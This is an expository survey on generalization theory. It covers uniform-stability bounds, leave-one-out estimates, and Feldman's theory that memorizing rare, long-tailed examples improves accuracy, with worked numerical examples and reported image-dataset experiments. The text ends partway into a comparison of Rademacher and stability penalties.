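Suppose an algorithm has uniform stability β. Replacing one training example amounts to removing one and adding another, so the loss on any example changes by at most 2β. The true error therefore changes by at most 2β. The training error changes by at most 2β + 1/n, where the 1/n comes from the replaced example itself. The gap changes by at most 4β + 1/n, and its expectation is at most 2β. With probability at least 1 − δ,

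L(A_S) ≤ L_S(A_S) + 2β + (4nβ + 1)·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 2.7% if β is 1/n. The factor 4nβ grows with β, so the penalty passes 50% once β exceeds about 22/n, or 0.00045. If β is 1/√n, the penalty is 491%, and more data does not help, because 4nβ grows as fast as the square-root factor shrinks.

This failure matters because 1/√n is a natural level of stability. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, consider convex learning problems with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The penalty makes the solution stable to about 1/(λn), but it also adds error proportional to λ by pulling the solution away from the best fit. The two effects balance when λ is about 1/√n, and the stability is then also about 1/√n. The 2002 bound is therefore vacuous at the value of λ that gives the best guarantee on expected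 error.

### Sharper bounds and their limit

Feldman and Vondrak define stability by replacing an example. Write β′ for that version, which is at most 2β. Their paper contains two improvements. For a gap Δ between true and training error, they prove that the average of Δ² is at most 16β′² + 2/n, and that with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ 8·√((2β′ + 1/n)·ln(8/δ))

The 2002 proof allows for the case where every example shifts the gap as much as it can. The new proof of the second result considers hypothetical runs of the algorithm on many independent samples and selects one with nearly the largest gap. The selection method is itself stable to changes in the data, so even the selected run has a small gap on average. Large gaps must therefore be rare.

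By Chebyshev's inequality, Δ exceeds any t > 0 with probability at most the average of Δ² divided by t², so a bound on that average also gives a guarantee for a single sample. The penalties below are for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | β′ = 1/n | β′ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | 2.7% | 491% |
| Feldman and Vondrak, high probability | 14.0% | 171% |
| Feldman and Vondrak, average of Δ² | 2.8% | 8.5% |

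At this sample size, the high-probability version is still vacuous for β′ = 1/√n, though it shrinks with more data and reaches 30% at 50 million examples. The bound on Δ² is much tighter at δ = 0.05, but it loosens quickly as δ falls, reaching 60% at δ = 0.001.

Feldman and Vondrak improved the high-probability result again in 2019, to a constant times β′·log n·log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n). According to Liu and Lu's *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020), Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020) then reduced the first term to β′·log n·log(1/δ) with a simpler proof. With β′ = 1/√n, 50,000 examples and natural logarithms, the 2019 expression is about 68% and the 2020 one about 15%, before multiplying by the constants. These statements leave the constants unspecified, so they show how the penalty scales but give no usable percentage.

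Liu and Lu show that the scaling can hardly be improved. For any β′ up to 1 and any n, they construct a problem and an algorithm with stability β′ whose gap is at least β′/4 + 1/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. The inputs are vectors along a huge number of directions. Each vector is equally likely to point either way along its direction, and its label is the vector itself. For each direction in the training set, the algorithm shifts its prediction slightly toward the vector it saw. The shift lowers the loss on every training example, but on fresh inputs it raises the loss as much as it lowers it, because the opposite vector is equally likely. The 1/√n term comes from sampling chance, since longer vectors have higher loss and a sample may contain fewer of them than expected.

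So no bound that uses only β′, n and the range of the loss can be of smaller order than β′ + 1/√n. The upper and lower bounds agree only in how they scale. For β′ = 1/√n and 50,000 examples, the lower bound is just 0.13 percentage points. The lower bound also concerns one artificial algorithm, and another algorithm with the same stability may have a much smaller generalization gap.

*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Greenberg and colleagues, 2019) connects stability to Rademacher complexity. Its bound covers algorithms that use the sample to choose a class of functions and then choose a function from that class. The bound becomes a Rademacher bound if the class is the same for every sample, and a uniform stability bound if the class contains only one function.

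### Ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear function w·x by minimizing the average squared error plus λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and the labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1.

Let w be the solution on all n examples, and w + Δ the solution after dropping the i-th term from the sum. Because of the term λ‖w‖², either objective rises by at least λ‖Δ‖² between its own minimum and the other solution. The two objectives differ only in the i-th example's loss divided by n, so adding the two inequalities gives

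2λ‖Δ‖² ≤ (loss of w + Δ on zᵢ − loss of w on zᵢ) / n

The squared error changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the prediction, and the prediction changes by at most ‖Δ‖. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2‖Δ‖/n, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1/(λn). The loss on any example then changes by at most 2/(λn), which is the uniform stability. This value matches the general formula in Bousquet and Elisseeff's paper.

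With 50,000 examples, λ = 1 gives a stability of 0.00004, and the 2002 penalty on the squared error is 0.049. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.44, which is vacuous because always predicting 1/2 has a squared error of at most 0.25. But a larger λ can increase the error itself. If every input and every label is 1, ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 1/2 and has a squared error of 0.25, while with λ = 0.1 it predicts 0.91 and has an error of only 0.008.

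For classification, Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the theorem to the ramp loss, which changes gradually with the margin and so avoids the problem of losses that are only 0 or 1. Their example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalizes margins below 1 and adds the same penalty λ‖w‖². With inputs of length at most 1, λ = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the stability penalty is 11.5%. The Rademacher norm bound for linear functions gives a smaller penalty of 4.7%, using the fact that the support vector machine's weights never have a length above √(1/λ), because the zero vector already achieves an objective of 1. With λ = 0.01, the stability penalty is 110% and the Rademacher penalty is 10.8%. The later stability bounds scale better with λ, but their constants are needed to tell which approach gives the smaller penalty at this sample size.

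### Gradient descent on convex losses

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average training loss fastest. Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that it is uniformly stable when the loss is convex and smooth, even without a penalty on the weights.

Imagine two runs on training sets that differ in one example. If both runs took a step on the same loss function, the step would not move their weights further apart, as long as the step size is small enough for the curvature of the loss. The two average losses differ in only one of n terms. If the gradient of each term has length at most G, this difference pushes the weights apart by at most 2G/n times the step size. After many steps the distance is at most 2G/n times the sum of all the step sizes. The loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, so

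β′ ≤ (2G²/n) × (sum of step sizes)

With G = 1, 50,000 examples and 1,000 steps of size 0.1, β′ is at most 0.004, so the expected gap is at most 0.4 percentage points. For a single sample at δ = 0.05, the 2002 bound is 439%, which is vacuous, while Feldman and Vondrak's bound on the average of Δ² gives 7.7%.

The number of steps controls the tradeoff between fit and stability, as λ does in ridge regression. Stopping early keeps β′ small but may leave the training loss high. Running ten times as long allows a better fit but makes the stability bound ten times larger. Hardt, Recht and Singer also proved a version for stochastic gradient descent, which uses randomly chosen examples at each step, so stability is measured by the expected loss over those choices. They conjectured that stability would help explain deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

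Uniform convergence can't always reproduce these results. Feldman and Vondrak cite a convex problem in which some algorithm that minimizes the training error has a generalization gap √d times that of stochastic gradient descent, where d is the number of weights. A uniform convergence penalty must cover every such minimizer, so it is too large for the solution that gradient descent finds.

### Nearest neighbors

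The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input, and the k-nearest-neighbor version takes a majority vote among the k closest. With k = 1 and distinct training inputs, the rule fits any labels, so the class of functions it can return has an empirical Rademacher complexity of 1 and the Rademacher bound is vacuous. The training error is always 0, so it can't be used to estimate the true error.

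The leave-one-out error, on the other hand, is provably accurate. Removing one example can change the answer on a fresh input only if that example was among its k nearest neighbors. All n examples are equally likely to be among them, so the probability is at most k/n, and the hypothesis stability is at most k/n. This argument requires nothing of the distribution or of the number of input features. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied all rules that depend only on the k nearest examples. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, quote their result as

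E[(L_loo − L)²] ≤ (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n²

For k = 1 and n = 50,000, the right-hand side is 0.000125. The typical difference between the leave-one-out error and the true error is therefore at most 1.1 percentage points. By Chebyshev's inequality, the difference is at most 5 points with probability at least 95%. Devroye and Wagner also mention a variant with (1 + 6k)/n on the right, which gives 5.3 points.

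The guarantee weakens as k grows. With k = 100, the first formula allows a typical difference of 11 points. For majority votes between two classes, Devroye and Wagner replace 6k with about 9.6√k, because removing one of 100 voters rarely changes the outcome. This lowers the allowed typical difference to 4.4 points.

Their paper also contains a bound whose failure probability falls exponentially with n. This should make it stronger, but in practice its constants cancel the advantage. For k = 1, inputs with two features and 50,000 examples, it guarantees a difference of at most 44 points with 95% confidence, while Chebyshev's inequality guarantees at most 5 points.

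Nearest neighbors can still predict badly under this guarantee. If the labels are coin flips, the true error is 50%, and the guarantee is only that the leave-one-out error will be close to 50% too.

### Sanity-check bounds

Hypothesis stability is harder to prove for most algorithms than for nearest neighbors. When two very different functions have nearly the same training error, one extra example can change which of them an algorithm that minimizes training error picks. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, therefore aimed only to show that the leave-one-out error is never much worse than the training error as an estimate of the true error.

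For an algorithm that minimizes the training error over a class of VC dimension d, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

|L_loo − L| ≤ (8/δ)·√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2) / n)

The proof uses the fact that if the best fit to all the data gets zᵢ wrong, the best fit to the rest gets it wrong too. Otherwise the second function would have made fewer mistakes on the full sample. So the leave-one-out error is at least the training error, and by uniform convergence the training error can't be far below the true error. The average leave-one-out error also equals the expected true error after training on one fewer example. Since the leave-one-out error can't be far below the true error, it can't often be far above it either.

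The bound is far too loose to be useful numerically. With d = 1, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 392%, and it falls below 50% only at about four million examples. It is still valuable because it shows that the leave-one-out error depends on d and n in the same way as the training error, apart from logarithms.

Kearns and Ron show that something like the factor 1/δ is unavoidable. The rule from the ten-input example, which always predicts the more common training label, has a true error of 50% when the labels are fair coin flips. If the sample contains equal numbers of pluses and minuses, removing any example leaves a majority of the opposite label, so the rule is wrong on every left-out example and the leave-one-out error is 100%. With 50,000 examples, this happens with a probability of about 0.36%, which a guarantee with exponentially small failure probability would rule out.

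Kearns and Ron also prove that error stability is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate leave-one-out error, even for a class of small VC dimension. For algorithms that minimize the training error, Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, found a form of stability that is necessary and sufficient for consistency, meaning the true error approaches the lowest in the class as n grows.

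### Interpolating rules

An interpolating rule has no useful uniform stability. Suppose a model trained without the input x predicts plus on x. If we add x to the training set with the label minus, an interpolating rule has to predict minus on x, so removing this example changes the loss on it from 0 to 1. The uniform stability is therefore 1 for every n. The same problem arises with real-valued predictions. If labels range from 0 to 1, one of the two extreme labels is at least 1/2 away from the prediction at x, so adding x with that label changes the squared error on it by at least 1/4. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that an algorithm with good uniform stability has to accept a significant number of training errors.

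The argument depends on a label that the distribution may never produce. Suppose the inputs form two well-separated groups, one with only plus labels and the other with only minus labels. The nearest-neighbor rule interpolates, yet removing an example changes no predictions unless it was alone in its group. With 50,000 examples and groups of equal size, the average memorization score is therefore practically zero. The uniform stability is still 1, because it also covers a hypothetical minus example in the plus group, and removing that example would change the prediction at its location.

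Averaging many models is a common way to make an unstable algorithm stable, but it doesn't necessarily help on the training examples. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, study subbagging, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages their predictions. For any algorithm with bounded outputs and any test point, they prove that removing a randomly chosen training example rarely changes the averaged prediction much. They point out that this guarantee does not cover the prediction on the removed example itself. For example, a rule might memorize the labels of its training examples and predict +1 everywhere else. If each subset contains half the data, a training example labeled −1 is in half of the subsets, so the averaged prediction on it is 0. Removing the example changes that prediction to +1, a shift of half the range, however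 large n is.

Average leave-one-out stability can work as a bound for interpolating models, and it limits excess error as well as the generalization gap. An algorithm that minimizes training error has, on average, a training error no higher than the lowest true error in its class. On average, its true error therefore exceeds its training error by at least its excess error over the best function in the class. Average leave-one-out stability is thus an upper bound on the expected excess error of a model trained on n − 1 examples, a result that Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) recall in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*.

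They apply this to regression with more features than examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Their upper bound on the average stability is smallest for the shortest of these vectors, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. The bound grows with the condition number of the data matrix, a measure of how strongly small changes in the labels can alter the solution. In a simulation with 1,000 features, 200 examples and noiseless labels, the test error was lowest for the shortest interpolating vector and rose steadily with the distance from it. The theorem by itself does not show that the shortest vector always predicts best, because that vector minimizes an upper bound on the stability, and the stability itself could be smallest for another solution.

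## When fitting rare examples lowers the error

An algorithm with good uniform stability has to leave some training labels unfitted. This lowers its accuracy by an amount that depends on how often the unfitted examples come up again in new data. Feldman's 2019 paper calculates the drop in accuracy in a simple model where many examples are rare. It concludes that the most accurate algorithm has to memorize labels, including those of examples that turn out to be useless.

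### A model with unknown frequencies

The model has N distinct points and defines no similarity between them. Each point has a randomly chosen label. In the case of most interest, the labels are independent, so the labels of other points give no information about a given point's label.

The frequency of a point is the probability that a fresh example is that point. Feldman starts from a fixed list of N numbers, gives every point a random number from the list, and divides by the total so that the frequencies add up to 1. An algorithm may use the list and n labeled examples, but not the assignment that makes some points common and others rare. The benchmark is the best achievable error, averaged over the random frequencies, labels and samples. The ten-input example is the special case in which all frequencies are equal.

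As in that example, the best algorithm stores the labels it has seen. For other inputs it predicts the most likely label, which doesn't require the stored labels.

### The cost of an unfitted singleton

A singleton is a point that occurs exactly once in the sample. For these points, Feldman's theorem reads

expected true error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

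τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a point, and the averages are over the random choice of frequencies. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that occurred once in n examples. The full theorem has similar terms for points that occurred twice, three times and so on.

The proof sums the error over all points, with each point contributing its frequency times the probability that the model mislabels it. Frequencies and labels are drawn independently and stay independent once the sample is known, so a point's expected contribution is its expected frequency, given the sample, times the chance of a wrong prediction. The sample contains the correct label of every point in it, so the best algorithm makes no errors on those points. Any sampled point that a model gets wrong adds its expected frequency to the model's excess over the best achievable error. On points outside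 the sample, no model does better on average than the best algorithm.

The last step is to find τ₁, the expected frequency of a singleton. A point with frequency α occurs exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, τ₁ is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by this probability.

### A correction to the theorem

Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026), in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*, show that this last step is wrong and that the theorem is false as stated. τ₁ accounts only for the singleton's own count, but the algorithm also has the counts of all the other points, which carry information about the singleton's frequency because the frequencies must add up to 1.

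Their counterexample has three points and three examples. Each point's weight, before dividing by the total, is 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3. If one point occurs once and another twice, the singleton's expected frequency is 0.3302, slightly below τ₁ = 0.3317. A model that mislabels the singleton in such samples but is otherwise optimal has less excess error than the theorem allows. With a different list of weights and 32 examples, τ₁ is more than 1,200 times too high for one type of sample, although such samples occur only about 0.04% of the time.

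Replacing τ₁ with the singleton's expected frequency given the whole sample corrects the theorem. Assylbekov and Takhanov also prove that τ₁ is correct on average, in the sense that the expected total frequency of all singletons equals τ₁ times their expected number. The original bound therefore still holds for a model that misses singletons at the same rate in every sample, but it can fail for a model that misses them mainly in samples where their expected frequency is lower. Whether Feldman's conclusions about long-tailed data hold for every algorithm remains open.

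### Atypical points and outliers

Whether a singleton is worth fitting depends on its frequency. Feldman calls a point atypical if its frequency is near 1/n, and an outlier if it is far rarer.

| Frequency of the point | Chance that it occurs exactly once | Added error if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10/n | 0.05% | 10/n |
| 1/n (atypical) | 37% | 1/n |
| 1/(100n) (outlier) | 1% | 0.01/n |

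Common points are hardly ever singletons, meaning points that appear exactly once in the sample. Any particular outlier is unlikely to appear at all, but there may be so many outliers that they make up a large share of the singletons. An algorithm given the frequencies of the points could ignore the outliers with almost no increase in error.

An algorithm cannot distinguish outliers from atypical points among the singletons in a sample, because each singleton appears once and has a label unrelated to its frequency. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove by symmetry that all singletons in a sample have the same expected frequency. The algorithm therefore has to fit the outliers, because skipping them would mean skipping atypical points too.

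A sample can contain many singletons even when memorizing them barely lowers the error. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the total probability of points with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. If no points have frequencies near that range, failing to fit the singletons can add a negligible amount to the error. For example, suppose n = 50,000, half of all new examples are points with frequencies below 1/(2n²), and the rest are points with frequencies above about 25/n. Nearly half the sample then consists of singletons, but getting all of them wrong adds at most 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points, to the error.

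### The numbers for Zipf's law

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Feldman cites evidence that image data is also long-tailed. In the SUN object-detection benchmark, a few object classes have many examples and most have few, and the same holds for the ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden.

For Zipf's law with N = n = 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, while the rarest point has a frequency of about 0.09/n. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so they account for about 8% of new examples (0.17 × 0.47). With two equally likely labels, an algorithm that guesses on singletons gets half of those wrong, which adds 4 points to the best achievable error of 8.5%. The best achievable error is that high because about 17% of new examples did not appear in the sample, and any algorithm has to guess their labels. With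 ten classes, the guessing algorithm is about 7 points worse than the optimum of about 15%. The correction does not affect these figures, because this algorithm misses singletons at the same rate in every sample.

In the same calculation, about 57% of the singletons have a frequency below 1/(3n), but they account for only 22% of the benefit of fitting singletons. An algorithm that could identify these singletons and leave only them unfitted would raise the error by less than 1 point.

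With ten times as many examples, only 2.4% of them are singletons, so a model needs to memorize less. But guessing on the singletons instead of memorizing them still raises the error from the best achievable 1.2% to 3.0%.

### Wrong labels

Feldman extends the model to data with some wrong labels. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. A singleton's label is still more likely to be right than any alternative, so the best algorithm fits it. Not fitting it adds 0.8 times as much error as it did without wrong labels, because the observed label's probability of being right is 0.8 higher than each alternative's. In the two-class Zipf example, guessing on singletons adds 3.2 points of error instead of 4. The best algorithm also fits wrong labels, because it can't tell which singletons have them.

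If a mislabeled example resembles many correctly labeled ones, they reveal the right label, and memorizing the wrong one can be harmful.

### Groups of similar examples

Real data, such as photographs, almost never contain the same point twice, so changing a model's answers on only the training images would barely change its true error. The argument that fitting rare examples lowers the error works only if fitting one image also changes the predictions on similar ones.

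Feldman therefore replaces points with subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, and the subpopulation's frequency is unknown. Feldman also assumes that a model's prediction on a training example is close to its prediction on a random member of the same subpopulation, and calls this coupling. For singletons, the strength of the coupling is a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. A model that always gets a training example wrong also gets at least a fraction λ₁ of its subpopulation wrong, so the error added by not fitting that example is λ₁ times as large as before. This version and the one for wrong labels both relied on the faulty step, so both need the corrected frequencies.

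The nearest-neighbor rule has λ₁ = 1 if every subpopulation is tight and far from the others. Feldman proves that λ₁ is close to 1 for linear classifiers with large margins when the inputs have many features and the subpopulations point in nearly orthogonal directions. Coupling is a plausible assumption for neural networks, but it has not been proved.

*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that for almost any distribution of two well-separated classes, some network with few parameters fits the whole training set but generalizes poorly. This network is built for the proof, so the result does not show that ordinary training finds such networks, but it does show that the benefit of memorization depends on the training method as well as on the data.

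### Tests on image datasets

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory's predictions that networks memorize many examples and that many of the memorized examples improve accuracy on particular test images. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet.

Measuring memorization scores directly requires retraining many times with and without each example, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training set. They estimated each example's score by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Every network contributes to the score of every example, and the typical error of a score is at most 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000. They also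 used these networks to estimate the influence of each training example on each test example, which is how much more often networks get the test example right when trained on that training example.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring images included mislabeled ones, whose removal should raise accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples scored above 0.25. MNIST had few high scores, as the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples per class.

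Removing an example from the training set is an imperfect test of the theorem, because the theorem concerns a model that is trained on the example but does not fit it.

To test the second, more specific prediction, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

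| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the affected test images in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet depended on a single training image. This matches the theory, in which a singleton is the only source of information about its subpopulation.

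Some pairs may have been selected by chance, because the estimates were noisy. To check the effect, Feldman and Zhang retrained on CIFAR-100 without the paired training images, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Across 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

The pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, because of how people collected the images. Such overlap is particularly common in CIFAR-100, so part of the measured benefit comes from test images that are almost copies of training images. Overlap does not explain most pairs, however, since more than 80% had an influence below 0.4 and usually showed similar images from different sources.

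The memorization score also misses some memorization. If a training set contains two near-copies of an image, the network can still learn the label from one when the other is removed, so both can have low scores even if the network stores their labels.

### Training that limits memorization

Differentially private training offers another test of the theory because it limits memorization by restricting how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites work by Papernot and colleagues in which private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The same networks reached 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. Private training also adds noise, so reduced memorization may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

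The theory also predicts that limiting memorization hurts smaller groups more. Feldman considers a ten-class problem with independent labels, 5,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, and an algorithm whose memorization scores never exceed 1/2. The algorithm would be right 10% of the time on a singleton left out of training, so it is right at most 60% of the time when the singleton is included. With 50,000 training examples, the limit adds 1.5 points to a best achievable error of 1.8%. With 10,000, it adds 3.5 points to 11.3%. If a dataset combines two such groups, the same limit therefore raises the smaller group's error by more than twice as much. These figures also hold after the correction, because the algorithm misses at least 40% of singletons on average in every sample.

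*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but defines the tail differently. It treats an example as long-tailed if the example's own noise pattern is extreme, however common its type is. A network can recognize such examples only by memorizing those patterns, so private training affects them most.

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that several regularization methods reduced networks' ability to fit random labels with little effect on test accuracy for real labels, which seemed to contradict the theory. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% test accuracy, so they were still memorizing. For the two methods that stopped slightly short of a perfect fit, test accuracy declined along with the ability to fit random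 labels.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorization more directly. They gave every training image a random label as well as its real one and trained an extra output layer to predict the random label from the network's internal features. If this layer succeeds, the features must identify individual images. They used the layer's accuracy as a stand-in for empirical Rademacher complexity and added a penalty that pushes the network toward features that cannot predict the random labels.

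The penalty's effect depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, it raised the test accuracy of a vision transformer by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered test accuracy for two architectures. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when the subset was large, although the networks memorized more on small subsets. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few examples, networks trained with the penalty could no longer recognize the rare classes. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has few examples of each subpopulation and hurts when it has many.

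This agrees with Feldman's model on small datasets and rare classes, but the gain on ImageNet seems to conflict with it. That conflict is uncertain, partly because the penalty did not remove memorization from the network when it acted only on the last layer, and random labels became easier to predict from earlier layers. When it acted on all twelve layers, it suppressed memorization throughout, but test accuracy no longer improved. The random-label measure also differs from the memorization score. On CIFAR-100, the networks with the penalty fitted the real training labels as well as before, so the experiment does not show what happens when a network leaves them unfitted.

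### Beyond image labels

In Feldman's model, memorizing a label helps only on new examples from the same subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that the benefit can extend beyond that subpopulation. They study linear regression in which each example combines a few features, some of them rare. The shortest weight vector that fits the data can recover the effects of features that occurred only once. It then predicts well on examples that combine several of these features, even if that combination never occurred in training.

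They found similar behavior in small neural networks that had to add up three handwritten digits. Some training inputs contained a character from another alphabet that occurred only once in the whole training set. Networks that memorized these inputs and processed each image separately could handle test inputs containing two such characters. Networks did much worse when strong regularization prevented memorization or when they processed the three images as one.

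There is less evidence from language. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that Zheng and Jiang found support for Feldman's account in language tasks, but cautions that it is unclear how closely typical datasets resemble the settings in which theorists prove memorization necessary. Singletons also appear in the theory of why language models state falsehoods. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) connects Feldman's result to a hallucination bound by Kalai and Vempala that uses facts seen only once in training. It treats these singletons as an indication of how many facts the training data lacks, whereas in Feldman's model a singleton is worth memorizing.

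For models that generate images, memorizing means reproducing a training example. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, memorize common examples earlier in training than rare ones and take longer to memorize datasets with longer tails. This does not contradict Feldman's theorem, which concerns the labels an accurate classifier has to fit, not the order in which a network learns them. But the rare examples that a classifier benefits most from memorizing can be the last that a generative model memorizes.

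## What the two measures say about a rule that memorizes points

Memorizing the labels of rare examples can lower the true error, but a developer who picks a model by its generalization bound may still choose one that doesn't memorize them. Feldman gives a small example and argues that empirical Rademacher complexity and leave-one-out stability both lead to a rule that fits no singletons. The argument holds for Rademacher complexity, but whether it holds for stability depends on how one does the calculation.

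### An example with two frequencies

The example contains n/2 atypical points, each with frequency 1/n, and n²/2 outliers, each with frequency 1/n². Each kind accounts for half of new examples. Each point is labeled plus or minus by a fair coin flip, and the learning algorithm has no information about which points are atypical and which are outliers. With n = 50,000 training examples, there are 25,000 atypical points and 1.25 billion outliers.

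When n is large, the number of times a point occurs in the sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of n times the point's frequency. For an atypical point the mean is 1, so the point is absent with probability 1/e (36.8%), occurs once with the same probability, and occurs twice with probability 18.4%. For an outlier the mean is 1/n, so the point occurs once with probability about 1/n and almost never twice. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of points of each kind gives the make-up of a typical sample.

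| | Atypical points | Outliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points seen once | 0.184n | 0.500n | 0.684n |
| Points seen twice | 0.092n | almost none | 0.092n |
| Points seen three or more times | 0.040n | almost none | 0.040n |
| Distinct points seen | 0.316n | 0.500n | 0.816n |
| Share of new examples that are unseen points | 18.4% | 50.0% | 68.4% |

Singletons therefore make up 68.4% of the sample, and 73% of them are outliers.

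The memorize-all rule stores the label of every point in the sample and flips a coin for any other input. Its training error is 0. Unseen points make up 68.4% of new examples, and the rule gets half of those wrong, so its true error is 34.2%. No algorithm does better on average without being given the frequencies.

The repeats-only rule stores the labels of points that occur at least twice and flips a coin for everything else, including the singletons. It gets half of the singletons wrong, so its training error is 34.2%. The points it stores account for 13.2% of new examples, and it gets half of the remaining 86.8% wrong, so its true error is 43.4%.

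Fitting the singletons thus lowers the true error by 9.2 points. Almost all of this gain comes from the atypical singletons, which account for 18.4% of new examples. The outlier singletons are far more numerous, but with 50,000 training examples they account for only 0.001% of new examples.

### The Rademacher penalty

Feldman considers the class of functions that memorize k points. Let each function give a fixed answer, +1 or −1, on at most k points and flip a coin on all others. A coin flip counts as 0 in the correlation with the random signs, because it is equally likely to agree or disagree with each sign.

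A lower limit on the complexity of this class follows from choosing any k distinct points in the sample and setting the answer on each to match its random signs as well as possible. A singleton has only one sign, so the function can always match it, which adds 1 to the sum Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ). A point that occurs twice has two signs. They agree half of the time, which adds 2, and cancel the other half, which adds nothing, so the average is again 1. Points that occur more often add at least 1 on average. The k points together add at least k, and a function can't gain from memorizing more points than the sample contains, so

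R̂_S ≥ min(k, distinct points seen) / n

The memorize-all rule needs a class with k of at least 0.816n, so the class's complexity is at least 0.816. Since the training error is 0, the upper bound on the true error is at least 81.6%, which is vacuous and more than twice the rule's true error of 34.2%.

Each additional singleton that a rule fits raises this lower limit on the penalty by 1/n but lowers the training error by only 1/(2n), because a coin flip would get the label right half the time. The sum of training error and penalty therefore rises by 1/(2n) with each singleton. A developer who picked k by structural risk minimization, which chooses the class with the lowest bound, would fit no singletons.

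The exact complexity is somewhat higher than the lower limit because the function's k points can be chosen after the signs are known, and the best choices are points with several signs that agree. For large n, a direct calculation gives the bounds below. They leave out the confidence term, which is 1.8 percentage points for 50,000 examples.

| Labels memorized | Training error | Complexity | Bound | True error |
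|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Points seen at least twice | 34.2% | 0.202 | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| All points seen | 0% | 0.837 | 83.7% | 34.2% |

The bound ranks the three rules in the reverse of the correct order. No other value of k brings the bound below 50%, so a developer who minimized the exact bound would choose a rule that memorizes no points.

Feldman notes that standard Rademacher bounds are too high by a factor of at least two. A sharper constant would tighten them but would not select the better rule here. The smallest penalty that covers a whole class is the largest generalization gap of any function in it, which can be calculated if all the frequencies are known. For the class with k = 0.816n, this gap is 43.4 points, reached by a function that is correct on the sampled outliers and the repeated points but wrong on every atypical point missing from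 the sample. For the class that the repeats-only rule needs, the largest gap is 9.2 points, and adding the training error of 34.2% again gives 43.4%. Even the tightest bound of this kind is therefore the same for both rules, although one of them is 9.2 points more accurate.

### The stability argument

Feldman makes the same claim about average leave-one-out stability, defined there as the average absolute value of the training examples' memorization scores. The absolute value makes no difference here, because training on an example never makes either rule do worse on it.

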